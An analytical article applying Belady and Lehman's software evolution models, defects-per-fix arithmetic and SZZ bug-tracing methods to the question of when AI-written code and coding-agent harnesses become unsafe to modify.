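# Whether software maintainability theory predicts when AI-written code and agent harnesses become unsafe to modify

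## What it means for software to become unsafe to modify

Software maintenance is the work of changing a program after people start using it. Developers fix faults, add features, and adapt the program to new laws, machines and versions of the software around it. Over a program's life, this usually costs more than writing it did. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied why large programs grow harder to change with age, and some concluded that a program can reach a state in which further changes do more harm than good. This problem matters again because of coding agents, in which a language model reads, edits and runs code over many steps to finish a task. Agents now write a large share of new software, and they run on software that its developers revise several times a week.

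Software is unsafe to modify when a change to it is likely to cause harm, such as a security flaw, wrong invoices, deleted records or an outage. A program can run without trouble for ten years and still be unsafe to modify if nobody has edited it in that time, because the trouble will start with the next edit. Safety also depends on the team, since the same code is safer to modify when the team has good tests and remembers why the code was written as it was.

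### One function and the three modules that use it

A British firm's office program might contain a function, a named and reusable piece of code, that takes a date as text and returns the day, month and year. Three modules (separate parts of the program) call this function. The invoicing module calls it on dates that clients type in, to work out when to send payment reminders. The accounts module calls it on the expiry dates of contractors' logins, which arrive in a file from an American personnel system. The records module calls it on dates that the program itself writes, with the year first, to decide which customer files are old enough to delete.

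The developer who wrote the function assumed that the month comes first, so the function reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March, and a client who meant 3 April gets a reminder a month early. This is a defect (also called a bug or fault), a mistake in code that makes it behave wrongly. A developer then makes a fix by changing the function to read the day first. The developer saves the fix as a commit, a recorded set of edits with a short note on their purpose, and opens a pull request, which submits the change for colleagues to review before anyone merges it into the shared copy of the code.

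Reminders now go out on the right day, but a contractor's login that should close on 4 March stays open until 3 April. Logins closed on time before the change, so this is a regression, and in this case also a security hole. An expiry date of "04/25/2026" instead stops the function with an error, because there is no month 25, and somebody finds out within hours.

The firm could have caught the regression earlier with a test suite if the suite had included the right inputs. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers, and developers usually run it on every change. A test of the accounts module that uses 3 March passes even if the function swaps the day and month, but a test that uses 25 April would then fail. A passing result therefore covers only the inputs that somebody thought of, and even a large test suite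 can miss the input that would expose the error.

Coupling is the degree to which one part of a program depends on another. All three modules have some coupling to the date function, but the accounts module has the tightest because it depends on undocumented behavior of the function. The records module passes in dates that can be read only one way, so the fix doesn't affect it. A proper repair would give the function a second input that states the order of day and month. The developer would then have to edit the modules that call the function to supply this input, and these further edits are called change propagation. Editing three callers takes an afternoon, but editing three hundred, some of them in code that other teams own, may take months, and each edit could introduce an error.

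A hurried developer might instead leave the function reading the day first and add a line to the accounts module that swaps the day and month beforehand. This works, but it creates technical debt, the extra future work that comes from a change made to meet an immediate need. When the personnel system later switches to year-first dates, somebody will have to discover the swap, probably from the errors it causes.

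### Three conditions that people run together

Developers call a program unmaintainable in at least three different situations, and the remedies differ.

In one of them, a fix introduces on average at least one new defect. The date repair, for example, removed the early reminders but introduced the open logins. One such fix means little, but if fixes across the whole program average one new defect each, repair no longer reduces the number of defects, however many people do it. Above that average, each round of repair leaves the program worse. A 1976 mathematical model of large programs gave this idea its classic form. The average ignores severity, so replacing early reminders with open logins counts as no change even though open logins are clearly worse.

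A backlog can also grow when every repair helps. Suppose the firm's developers repair five defects a week without introducing any, while new features and users' reports add eight. The backlog grows by three a week because the firm has too few developers or adds features too quickly, and it can hire people or slow down. Neither remedy is enough for a program past break-even, where more repair work only produces more defects. A firm that confuses the two situations may rewrite a program that only needed two more developers, or keep adding developers to a program that each repair makes worse.

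In the third situation, nobody can tell whether a change broke anything. No test covers the American file, the person who set it up has left, and the login stays open for a month without anyone noticing. The firm can count only the defects that somebody detects, so it cannot find out how many new defects each fix introduces, and a program with poor checks looks healthier on paper than one with good checks. A program with thorough tests may be past break-even, with some test failing after every repair. That is exhausting for its developers but less dangerous than it sounds, because the tests stop bad changes before they reach users. Of the three situations, the inability to check is probably the most dangerous in practice, and it can hide either of the others.

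### Coding agents and the harness around them

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, sometimes called the scaffold, is the software that turns that text into work on a codebase. It supplies the model's standing instructions, tools and permissions, and the parts of the code and conversation that the model sees. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li et al., 2026) follows one run of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, starting from a failing test. At each turn, the model reasons about the next step and requests a tool, such as a shell command or a file edit. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole history back to the model. The loop repeats until the tests pass.

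An agent given the complaint about early reminders would do the same. It would search for the date function, change it, run the tests and open a pull request. Much like a new employee in their first week, it would look at the American personnel file only if a test, an instruction or its own search led there. An agent can search much faster and may read all three modules in seconds, but whether it does depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness determines which files the model can open and what happens to earlier findings when the conversation grows too long to send in full.

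A harness is itself a program with defects, and there are already real cases of two of the conditions above in harnesses. In the five open-source harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined, issues came in faster than the maintainers closed them. This is only a rough sign of a growing defect backlog, because issue lists also include feature requests and duplicates. The evidence on checking is firmer, since every concrete case of lost quality that they traced in Qwen Code had passed all of the project's automated checks. Those checks test whether the harness's code runs correctly, but the loss was in how the model behaved after the harness changed.

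### How much code agents write

The largest count comes from *Octoverse* (2026), an annual report on activity data from GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects and many companies' code. Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. The figure covers only first drafts by agents that GitHub can detect, and GitHub treats it as a minimum, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. It does not measure lines of code or quality.

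Other counts are much smaller. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) covers only public GitHub repositories and counts only pull requests that carry a visible mark of an agent. It found such a mark on 30.1% of October's pull requests across 32 programming languages. Its figures for six leading agents total about two million pull requests a week, or some nine million a month, which is less than a tenth of GitHub's number. Private repositories and unmarked work presumably account for most of the gap, so counts of agent pull requests are comparable only when they cover the same kinds of repositories and identify agent work in the same way.

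Agent-written code is hard to identify even when it is public. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, used several methods to search more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. They found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code in data up to late 2025. A search for the agent's own account name, the signal most adoption studies rely on, recovered 28,154 of them, about one in thirty. Even the larger figure is a lower bound, since some agents commit under the developer's name and leave no trace.

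Companies report a different quantity, the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). At Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to Fortune (2026). The share was in the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Both companies sell AI, and neither is typical. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole. The closest available figure comes from a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. Its 1,149 respondents estimated from memory that AI had generated or significantly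 assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, though "assisted" is a broad term (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

The growing volume of code matters more because checking does not seem to have kept pace. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. After firms brought in agents, developers produced more code, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Part of the gain never reached the finished software. The extra review and revision could mean that agents' changes are worse, or only that they are larger and more numerous, and the difference matters for the question of defects per fix. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests on GitHub change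 more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest, which fits the second explanation but hardly settles the matter.

Amplifying sampled 268 agent pull requests that developers had merged in the summer of 2026, and found that no person other than the author had reviewed 56% of them. The sample covered repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of public interest). It is small, and the share varied widely from agent to agent. Automated tests or a second AI system may still have examined the unreviewed changes. But where the tests are thin, merging changes that nobody has read can leave a program whose recent changes nobody understands.

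### Written by AI, maintained by AI, and the harness

Studies of "AI code" mix AI-written code with AI-maintained code, and the two need separate treatment. AI-written code is code whose first version came from a model, though people may maintain it for years afterwards. AI-maintained code is code that agents continue to change, whoever wrote it first. The date function, for example, might have been written in 2009 and changed only by agents since last spring. Both patterns are common. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the very start or after years of development, with few in between. They also found that agents visible through pull requests appear mostly to build features, while those visible through commits appear mostly to do maintenance. A study that collects only pull requests will therefore include a lot of feature work and rather little maintenance.

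The clearest candidates for AI-maintained code are repositories in which agents co-author most commits. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports finding such repositories on GitHub as early as October 2025. Co-authorship doesn't show that agents maintain the code alone, since a person may have directed every step. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) studies the handover between AI and human maintenance by examining what agents' pull requests leave behind after the merge and who makes the follow-up fixes.

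Harnesses need to be judged separately because a fault in one can degrade the work of every agent that runs on it, even in codebases whose owners changed nothing, whereas a fault in the date function harms one firm. AI-written code and harnesses still overlap. Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code, and Anthropic also makes the harness behind Claude Code, so that harness is very likely both written and maintained by AI.

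## The arithmetic of fixes that introduce new defects

The theory started from OS/360, the operating system for IBM's mainframe computers in the 1960s and 1970s. Like an agent's harness, it sat underneath other people's work, and a fault in it could disturb every program that a customer ran. IBM kept issuing releases that mixed repairs, new functions and support for new machines. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) asked whether these releases followed any pattern that a manager could use to plan the next one.

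### Twenty-one releases of OS/360

For each release, Belady and Lehman knew the date, the number of modules in the system and the number of modules developers had "handled", meaning worked on while preparing the release. They dropped the first release, because no outside user had yet reported faults in it, and another that was a side development. That left 21 sets of observations.

The system grew by about 200 modules a release. Developers handled about 11 modules a day, and this rate stayed nearly constant over the life of the system, although IBM changed its methods, tools and staff size. But the share of modules handled in each release rose. On the curve that Belady and Lehman fitted, it was about 14% at the start, 26% by the tenth release and 62% by the twentieth.

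Developers handled 11 modules a day at both the fifth and the twentieth release. The fifth required them to handle about 300 modules, or 27 days' work. The twentieth required about 2,950, or 268 days' work, so it took about ten times as long.

Belady and Lehman read the rising share as a sign of growing complexity. In a program with a clean structure, a change stays where the developer makes it, but as the structure decays, a change forces edits all over the system. But the share also depends on how much work goes into a release. A nine-month release will touch more of the system than a one-month release, whatever the state of the code. Because the daily rate was constant and the gaps between releases were growing faster than the system, the share would have risen even without decay. The data fit both explanations. Belady and Lehman called the measure inadequate and used it because it was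 the only one they had figures for.

Their most practical finding was that unusually large releases went badly. All but three releases added fewer than about 400 modules net. The first exception was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two ran badly late and performed disappointingly, and after one of them, release 20, IBM had to split the operating system into at least two independent systems. Belady and Lehman's explanation was that testers find only the faults they think to look for, and users find the rest. If developers make too many changes before users have exercised them, the faults become entangled and much harder to fix. This is plausible and close to what many teams now believe about small, frequent releases, but the evidence is only three releases of one program.

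The most common complaint about this work is that it rests on too little data. The Shape of Code blog post *Three books discuss three small data sets* (2019) counts 19 releases in Lehman and Belady's 1985 book and points out that the same few points reappear in plot after plot. The 1976 paper did at least include least-squares fits, and Belady and Lehman warned that so few points called for extreme care. They also looked for the same patterns in other systems. In *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, they reported steady work rates of about six modules a day for a smaller IBM operating system, eight for a military stock-control system and 0.8 for another manufacturer's operating system. Module sizes differ between systems, so only the steadiness of these rates is comparable.

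### The laws and how they fared

Belady and Lehman drew three general statements from OS/360 and called them laws. The law of continuing change is that people keep changing a program they use until it becomes cheaper to freeze it and build a new one. Treude argues in *Disposable Implementations* (2026) that coding agents have made replacements cheaper to write but not necessarily cheaper to check. The law of increasing entropy is that a program's structure gets worse over time unless somebody works to maintain it. The law of statistically smooth growth is that measures such as size vary irregularly from one release to the next but follow regular long-run trends.

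Lehman kept revising the list. It had five laws by 1978 and eight by 1996, as Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) recount in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*. The additions included a constant rate of work, continuing growth and declining quality. From 1980 he applied the laws only to programs that take part in some human activity, such as payroll or the office program with the date function. The laws don't cover a program that computes square roots to a fixed specification, because it is finished once it is correct.

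Later researchers confirmed only some of this. Every study of open-source programs that Herraiz and colleagues tabulated supports the laws of continuing change and continuing growth, but most of those studies rejected increasing complexity, the law that matters most for safe modification. Pirzada's 1988 thesis on the Unix operating system, which they also review, found the predicted slowdown only in the commercial versions. The research and academic versions grew rapidly, and the academic ones grew faster with time.

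*Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) tested all eight of Lehman's laws on 705 releases of nine open-source C programs. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. The results for complexity depended on the measure. Total coupling through shared variables rose in all nine programs, as one would expect in any program that grows, but coupling divided by the number of possible pairs of modules fell in eight of them. That divisor grows with the square of the number of modules, so a program can look simpler just because it has grown. We can't tell from either measure whether the next change will be harder to make.

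They also rejected the constant rate of work for all nine. But one of their tests compared the number of changes per day with a series that never varied, which almost no real project could match. Belady and Lehman had claimed only a steady average with cycles around it. Open-source teams also tend to grow, so a rising rate of work there doesn't tell us much about a company with a fixed budget.

A deeper problem with the law of increasing complexity is that if a program's structure doesn't decay, a defender of the law can always say that somebody must have done the work to prevent it. The Shape of Code blogger similarly complains that the laws in general are too vague to prove wrong and so of no use for prediction. The law has little support as a forecast that a particular codebase will decay. It is more useful as a warning that upkeep takes work, and Belady and Lehman turned that part of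 it into a model.

### Progressive and anti-regressive work

They divided a maintenance budget into three parts. Progressive work adds functions and removes faults, and users notice it. Anti-regressive work keeps the program fit to change, through documentation, restructuring and learning how the code works. In the office program, writing a test for the American personnel file would count as anti-regressive. The rest of the budget goes on complexity, the extra effort every task takes because people skipped anti-regressive work earlier.

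Suppose each unit of progressive work needs a quarter of a unit of anti-regressive work to keep complexity from growing. A team with the capacity for 100 units of work a month can then do 80 units of progressive work every month indefinitely. If its manager cancels the anti-regressive work, the team delivers 100 units of progressive work in the first month and looks more productive, but it leaves 25 units of anti-regressive work undone. This backlog makes later work take more effort, the next month adds to it, and progressive work starts to fall. The team can recover only by devoting more than the usual share of its effort to anti-regressive work for a while, which reduces progressive work further.

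Belady and Lehman simulated managers who reacted to this by neglecting upkeep until output dropped, ordering a clean-up, and relaxing once things improved. The simulated program grew in cycles that resembled those of OS/360, while complexity still rose over the long run. The resemblance is suggestive, but a model with adjustable thresholds can reproduce a cycle even if its assumed cause is wrong. The model also didn't represent the code itself, including how often a repair creates a new fault, which needs separate treatment.

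### One fix leads to another

Let b be the average number of new defects that one fix introduces. Each original defect takes one fix, which leaves b new defects. Those take b more fixes, which leave b² defects, and so on. The total number of fixes per original defect is therefore 1 + b + b² + b³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − b) when b is below 1.

At b = 0.2, each original defect eventually takes 1.25 fixes. At 0.5 it takes 2, and at 0.9 it takes 10. At b = 1, the break-even point, the total grows without limit. A team that goes from 0.2 to 0.5 will need somewhat more fixes per defect, but one that goes from 0.9 to 0.95 will need twice as many, 20 instead of 10. Close to break-even, a small error in estimating b therefore makes a large difference to the forecast.

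The sum holds only if a follow-up fix is as risky as the first. It may well be riskier, since the developer is working in code that someone has just changed. If the first fix introduces 0.2 defects and each later one 0.5, the total is 1.4 fixes per original defect instead of 1.25.

The best-known estimate of the risk comes from Brooks (1975), who wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that a fix has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another defect. If each bad fix introduces one new defect, b lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and each original defect needs between 1.25 and 2 fixes on average. If some bad fixes introduce several, b is higher. Brooks gave no data for this range. He had managed the OS/360 project, and he cited an earlier talk by Lehman and Belady on how programs deteriorate, so his account and theirs are hardly independent. The figure is best taken as an experienced manager's judgement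 about the software of his time.

His reasons have held up better than the number. A defect shows up as a local failure, so the repairer fixes that failure, but the cause or the consequences may lie elsewhere. The repairer usually didn't write the code and is often a junior programmer. Belady and Lehman also observed that repairs are given to newcomers, who know least about the system as a whole. They added that a programmer who removes a fault changes the design, usually in a hurry, whereas a mechanic who replaces a worn part returns the machine to its original state.

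In a second model in the 1976 paper, Belady and Lehman sorted the faults in a system by their history. Some were left over from the original design, some came from fixing those, some came from fixing the fixes, and so on. The number of possible histories doubles with every round of repair, reaching 64 by the seventh, even if developers remove exactly as many faults as they add. Belady and Lehman argued that such a mixture is harder to work on, partly because one fault can hide another until somebody repairs the first. They didn't test this, but it is a good reason not to treat a steady count of open defects as a sign of health.

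### Fixes in reliability models

Engineers who forecast failures faced the same problem. A software reliability growth model predicts how often a program will fail from its past failures. The classic version, the Jelinski-Moranda model, assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, K, that its failure rate is proportional to the number of faults remaining, and that each failure leads immediately to a perfect fix. Under these assumptions, a program that began with 100 faults has 50 left after 50 fixes and fails half as often.

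Goel and Okumoto dropped the assumption that every fix works. In their version, which *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) reproduces, the failure rate before failure number i is λ[K − p(i − 1)], where λ is the failure rate that each fault contributes. The 2025 paper defines p as the probability of imperfect debugging, but the formula makes sense only if p is the probability that a fix works. Otherwise a team whose fixes always worked would never reduce the failure rate. With p = 0.8, the program that began with 100 faults has 60 left after 50 fixes.

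A fix can fail to remove its fault, and it can also introduce a new one. The formula in *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) uses separate probabilities for removing a fault (p) and introducing one (r), so progress depends on p − r. If every attempted fix removes its fault, the number of defects stops falling when each attempt introduces one new defect on average, but if only nine attempts in ten succeed, it stops falling at 0.9. A team that counts every attempted fix as a success will therefore overestimate how many new defects it can introduce before the total stops falling.

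Other models make the number of new faults depend on time. One of Yamada's formulas, which *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) lists among several for imperfect debugging, assumes that new faults arrive at a steady rate and that developers find a constant fraction of the hidden ones. If a program starts with 100 faults and gains two a month, and its team finds a tenth of the hidden faults each month, then after five years the team has found about 200 faults and about 20 are still hidden. With perfect fixes, the number found would have levelled off at 100. The formula describes a program that never becomes free of faults, but it cannot describe one past break-even, because the number of new faults doesn't depend on how many fixes the team makes.

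### The size at which growth stops

Belady and Lehman's growth model links repair to size. A team has h hours of work a month. Repairing a defect takes R hours and adding a module takes E hours. If r defects appear each month and the program has m modules, the hours divide as follows:

h = R r + E dm/dt

Here dm/dt is the number of modules that the team adds in a month. Defects come from two sources. Each hour of work produces F of them, whether the developer is repairing or building. Each existing module produces D a month simply by being there, since larger and older programs attract more errors. So:

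r = F h + D m

Putting the second equation into the first and rearranging gives:

E dm/dt = h(1 − RF) − R D m

The right-hand side shrinks as the program grows. It reaches zero, and growth stops, when

m = h(1 − RF)/(RD)

Belady and Lehman called this the critical size. A program approaches it ever more slowly but never reaches it, because each new module adds to the repair work. One repair takes R hours, and each hour produces F new defects, so RF equals b, the number of new defects per fix.

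As an example with invented but not absurd numbers, suppose the team has 10,000 hours a month, each repair takes 10 hours, each hour of work introduces 0.02 defects, and 0.05 defects appear per module per month. Then b is 0.2 and the critical size is 10,000 × 0.8 / 0.5, or 16,000 modules. At that size, 800 defects a month come from the existing modules and 200 from the team's own work. Repairing all 1,000 takes the full 10,000 hours, leaving none for new modules. The table changes one quantity at a time.

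| Change from the starting values | b | Critical size (modules) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 16,000 |
| New defects per hour (F) double to 0.04 | 0.4 | 12,000 |
| Hours (h) fall by half to 5,000 | 0.2 | 8,000 |
| Hours per repair (R) double to 20 | 0.4 | 6,000 |
| Hours per repair (R) rise to 50 | 1.0 | 0 |

Halving the team after the program has reached 16,000 modules makes the backlog grow by 400 defects a month, even though the code is no worse than before and b is still 0.2. The program still produces 800 defects a month, but the smaller team can repair only 500, and its repairs introduce another 100.

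Slower repair does the most damage because R counts twice, once in the hours needed to fix each defect and again in b. If a program becomes so tangled that a ten-hour repair takes fifty, it reaches break-even even though nobody has become more careless. Belady and Lehman's equations keep R constant, so this goes beyond their model, but it would follow from their law of increasing entropy if that law held. It also shows why the critical size differs from the end of a program as Brooks describes it, when fixing no longer reduces the number of defects. A program can stop growing at b = 0.2, while repair becomes useless only at b = 1.

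Belady and Lehman offered the model as an illustration of how one might reason, and they gave no values of R, E, F or D for OS/360. They believed that even if the details changed, a program's size would still have a limit as long as a bigger program produced even slightly more errors.

### A backlog that grows at b = 0.2

In the growth model, the team repairs every defect first and builds features in the hours left over. Few companies work like that. More often, a company promises a list of features and repairs defects in the remaining time. The backlog of defects can then grow even when the team is well short of break-even.

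Suppose a team ships 100 features a month and each brings 0.5 defects, which makes 50 new defects. The team also makes 60 fixes a month with b = 0.2. Those fixes remove 60 defects and add 12, a net gain of 48. The backlog grows by two a month although the team makes more fixes than the features make defects, and a manager who compares 60 with 50 will think that the team is ahead. In general, the backlog grows when

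features × defects per feature > fixes × (1 − b)

To keep the backlog constant, the team needs 62.5 fixes a month at b = 0.2, 100 at b = 0.5, and 500 at b = 0.9.

This team and one past break-even both have a growing list of defects, so they look alike from the outside. The five open-source harnesses whose maintainers closed issues more slowly than users opened them could be in either position. In principle, pausing new features would distinguish the two. During the pause, 60 fixes at b = 0.2 would shorten the list by 48 in the first month. At b = 1 the list would stay the same length, and above that it would grow. The test works only if developers or users find new defects promptly.

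### What cheap AI labour changes

Belady and Lehman wrote about teams of people, so applying their equations to coding agents is an inference. The numbers here are again invented.

If agents increase labour hours tenfold and nothing else changes, the critical size in the example rises from 16,000 modules to 160,000. But agents may also make more errors per hour, if only because they do more in an hour. If F rises from 0.02 to 0.05, b becomes 0.5 and the critical size is 100,000. At F = 0.09 it is 20,000, only a quarter more than the original 16,000 despite ten times the labour. At F = 0.1, b reaches 1 and the critical size is zero.

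An agent's errors per hour matter only in combination with its repair time, however. If an agent makes five times as many errors per hour as a person but finishes a repair in a fifth of the time, the two changes cancel and b stays at 0.2. The critical size then rises to 800,000 modules, because each repair is faster. The number of defects an agent leaves behind per completed fix therefore matters more than whether it writes sloppier code than a person.

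The critical size doesn't depend on E, the hours needed to write a module, so writing modules faster only makes a program reach that size sooner. In the original example, a team starting from nothing reaches half the critical size in about 69 months at 50 hours per module, and in about 7 months at 5 hours. A company that uses agents mainly to write features may therefore face in its first year the repair burden that an older company faced after a decade, with developers who have had less time to learn the code.

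When b is above 1, the harm grows in proportion to the number of fixes. At b = 1.1, a team that makes 1,000 fixes a month ends the month with 100 more defects than if it had done nothing, and a fleet of agents that makes 10,000 ends it with 1,000 more. The only remedy is to lower b, for instance with tests that catch bad fixes before they are merged. Review could also lower b, but adding agents doesn't give people more hours to review. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms brought in agents. If reviewers respond by reading less carefully, F rises even if nothing else changes.

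A company can also become dependent on the extra labour. Suppose the team with ten times the labour and F at 0.05 lets its program grow to 80,000 modules, below the limit of 100,000. If the price of the agents then doubles and the company halves their use, the limit drops to 50,000 and defects pile up in a program that used to be manageable. Belady and Lehman pointed out the same risk for companies that cut their programming staff.

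The weakest point in this reasoning may be the assumption that more agents mean more useful hours. IBM's developers kept handling 11 modules a day even though the company changed its staffing and tools a good deal. If the limit there was coordination, because people had to agree on what the system should do and whether a change was right, then extra agents would run into it too. Neamtiu and colleagues found growing work rates in open-source programs, which suggests that no fixed ceiling applies everywhere. But those projects kept gaining people, each of whom could review code as well as write it.

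## Estimating how often a change introduces a defect

The break-even arithmetic depends on b, the average number of new defects per fix. Projects don't normally record b, so a team has to estimate it from the history of its code. The team lists the fixes, traces each one to the change that introduced the defect, and counts how often that change was itself a fix. It then corrects the count for tracing errors and allows for defects that nobody has found yet. If the team counts features instead of fixes, the same method gives defects per feature, which the backlog formula also needs. Every step introduces errors, and some are large enough to double the estimate.

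### Listing the fixes

The simplest way to find fixes is to search commit messages for words such as "fix", "bug", "error" and "fail". In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry used such a search on telephone exchange software and assigned a purpose to nearly 98% of the changes. That figure doesn't measure how many of the assignments were correct. A keyword search would count "Fix spelling on the help page" as a fix, although it doesn't correct the program's behavior, and would miss "Update date handling", which may well be a repair.

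Bug reports are no more reliable. Herzig (2013) examined more than 7,000 issue reports and code changes by hand and found feature requests filed as bugs, as well as "tangled" commits that combined a repair with unrelated tidying. It is therefore unsafe to assume, as research on version histories usually does, that each bug report describes a real fault and each commit makes a single change. A team can check its own list in a day or so by reading a random hundred of the commits that the search accepted and another hundred that it rejected.

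### Tracing a fix with SZZ

The standard method for tracing a defect to the change that introduced it is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who described it in *When do changes induce fixes?* (2005). It assumes that the lines a fix removes were the faulty ones, so the last change to those lines before the fix introduced the defect.

Suppose the office program should send a reminder when an invoice is 30 days old but sends it a day late. A developer makes the fix below, where a minus marks a deleted line and a plus marks an added one. An edited line appears as a deletion followed by an addition.

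```
 def needs_reminder(invoice, today):
-    days = (today - invoice.sent).days
-    return days > 30
+    age = (today - invoice.sent).days
+    return age >= 30
```

The defect was the ">" in the last line, which should have been ">=". The developer also renamed "days" to "age", which does not change what the program does.

Three earlier commits had changed this function. The March commit added it with a correct limit of ">= 60". In June somebody shortened the period to 30 days and typed ">" by mistake, so the June commit is the bug-introducing change. In September a formatting tool changed only the spacing of the last line.

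For each of the two deleted lines, SZZ uses Git's "git blame" command to find the last commit that changed the line before the fix. That is the March commit for the first line and the September commit for the second. SZZ therefore returns two commits that did not introduce the defect and misses the one that did.

Later variants fix some of these problems. AG-SZZ ignores edits to spacing and comments, so it skips September and finds June, but it still returns March as well because of the renamed variable. MA-SZZ also skips merges and similar housekeeping, and RA-SZZ skips restructuring. L-SZZ keeps only the candidate that changed the most lines, which would be March. R-SZZ keeps only the most recent candidate, which would be June. That is the right answer, but only because the mistake happens to be newer than the renamed line. If the developer had put the renaming in a separate commit, March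 would not have been a candidate.

No filter helps when a fix only adds lines. Suppose the program also sends reminders to clients who have already paid, and the developer fixes this by adding a check at the top of the function. SZZ then has no deleted lines to trace. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.5% of fixes in the Linux kernel only add lines.

SZZ also fails when a defect is repaired in a different file from the change that introduced it. The fix to the date function left contractors' logins open too long, and a developer might repair that by editing only the accounts module. SZZ would then trace the edited line to a change made years ago and miss the date fix that caused the defect. Lyu and colleagues put such cases at 7.2% of kernel fixes in one count and 13.9% in the sample they tested. These cases are to be expected in tightly coupled code, so line tracing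 probably underestimates b most where a team has most reason to worry about it.

For someone who wants to know whether code is safe to modify, the fix to the date function has to count as introducing a defect, because it caused a regression. Lyu and colleagues use a narrower definition, and instruct their tracing agent to ignore commits that merely trigger an older fault. On that definition, the accounts module was always wrong, because it depended on the month coming first long before anybody touched the function, and the fix only exposed the fault. A tracer that follows this definition will miss some regressions.

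If a test can reproduce the defect, the team can run that test on older versions to find the first commit on which it fails. This identifies the change that introduced the defect more reliably than reading the history does, but it takes more computing, and very old versions may no longer build.

### How accurate the tracers are

Measuring a tracer's accuracy requires fixes for defects whose origin is already known. The largest collection comes from the Linux kernel. Since October 2013, its developers have added a "Fixes:" line to a fix's commit message to identify the commit that introduced the defect. A 2024 study led by Lyu gathered 76,046 pairs of fix and origin from these tags. Researchers delete the tag, give the tracer the rest of the fix, and compare the commit it identifies with the one the developer named.

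The tags are good evidence because people who know the code wrote them. But some are wrong, and a developer can add one only after working out where the defect came from, so the tagged defects may be easier to trace than the rest.

Precision is the share of the commits returned by a tracer that introduced the defect. Recall is the share of the commits that introduced the defect that the tracer returns. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two and reaches 1 only if both equal 1.

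Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, compared methods for finding the commit that introduced a bug, using 200 kernel fixes. The original 2005 algorithm scored an F1 of 0.54. The six later variants that use fixed rules all scored lower, between 0.44 and 0.52, although R-SZZ beat the original on a set of C projects from GitHub. LLM4SZZ, a 2025 method in which a language model chooses suspicious lines and judges the candidate commits, reached 0.64. A coding agent that received every earlier commit to the repaired files and had to pick the one responsible reached 0.81.

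The agent searched for a short piece of text from the fix instead of reading all of those commits. For example, one fix replaced a call to a function named "fsleep" in a place where the kernel must not pause. The agent searched for that name and went straight to the commit that had added the call. This also works on fixes that only add lines, because the agent can search for the name of whatever the new lines protect.

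A model might have seen old kernel fixes, tags included, during training, so Risse and Böhme repeated the test on 100 fixes published after their main model's training data ended. The agent did no worse, and the best combination of model and harness scored 0.86. Of the 13 failures they examined by hand, four involved defects that came from a file the fix hadn't touched, and three had tags that looked doubtful.

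In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code less help, providing a repository, the fix and a short request to find the change that introduced the defect, but no list of candidates. On 79 fixes from Java projects, it scored 0.771, against 0.392 for basic SZZ. The researchers studied the 22 cases in which its answer differed from the recorded one in at least one of three runs. The agent was wrong in six, the record was wrong in seven, and the other nine had no clear answer. After they corrected or removed these cases, the score rose to 0.938.

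The higher figure slightly overstates the agent's performance. It leaves out twelve cases, nine of which had no clear answer, and real projects will contain many cases like those nine. Kondo and colleagues also checked the records only where the agent disagreed with them, so a wrong record that the agent matched would have stayed in the data.

Agents also do worse on some projects than on the kernel. Given fixes from Apache projects, a family of open-source programs mostly written in Java, the agent that Lyu and colleagues built found only 45% of the commits that had introduced the defects. Defects in these projects often had more than one origin, and the agent tended to name just one. Discarding the answers the agent is unsure about would still leave many errors, because 40 of the 50 wrong answers they sampled came with high confidence.

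Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Kondo and colleagues paid about 17 cents per fix, and the setups Risse and Böhme tried cost 4 to 63 cents, so a thousand fixes would cost about $40 to $630. Checking the answers by hand will cost more.

### Counting and correcting

Suppose a team has 1,000 fixes from a past period. It traces every later fix in the repository, and the tracer names 180 of the 1,000 as the origin of a later defect. Some of these are innocent, and some guilty fixes are missing. If the tracer's precision is 0.6, then 108 of the 180 are guilty. If its recall is 0.7, those 108 are only 70% of the guilty fixes, so the true number is about 154. If each guilty fix introduced 1.1 defects on average, then

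b = 180 × (0.6 / 0.7) × 1.1 / 1,000 ≈ 0.17

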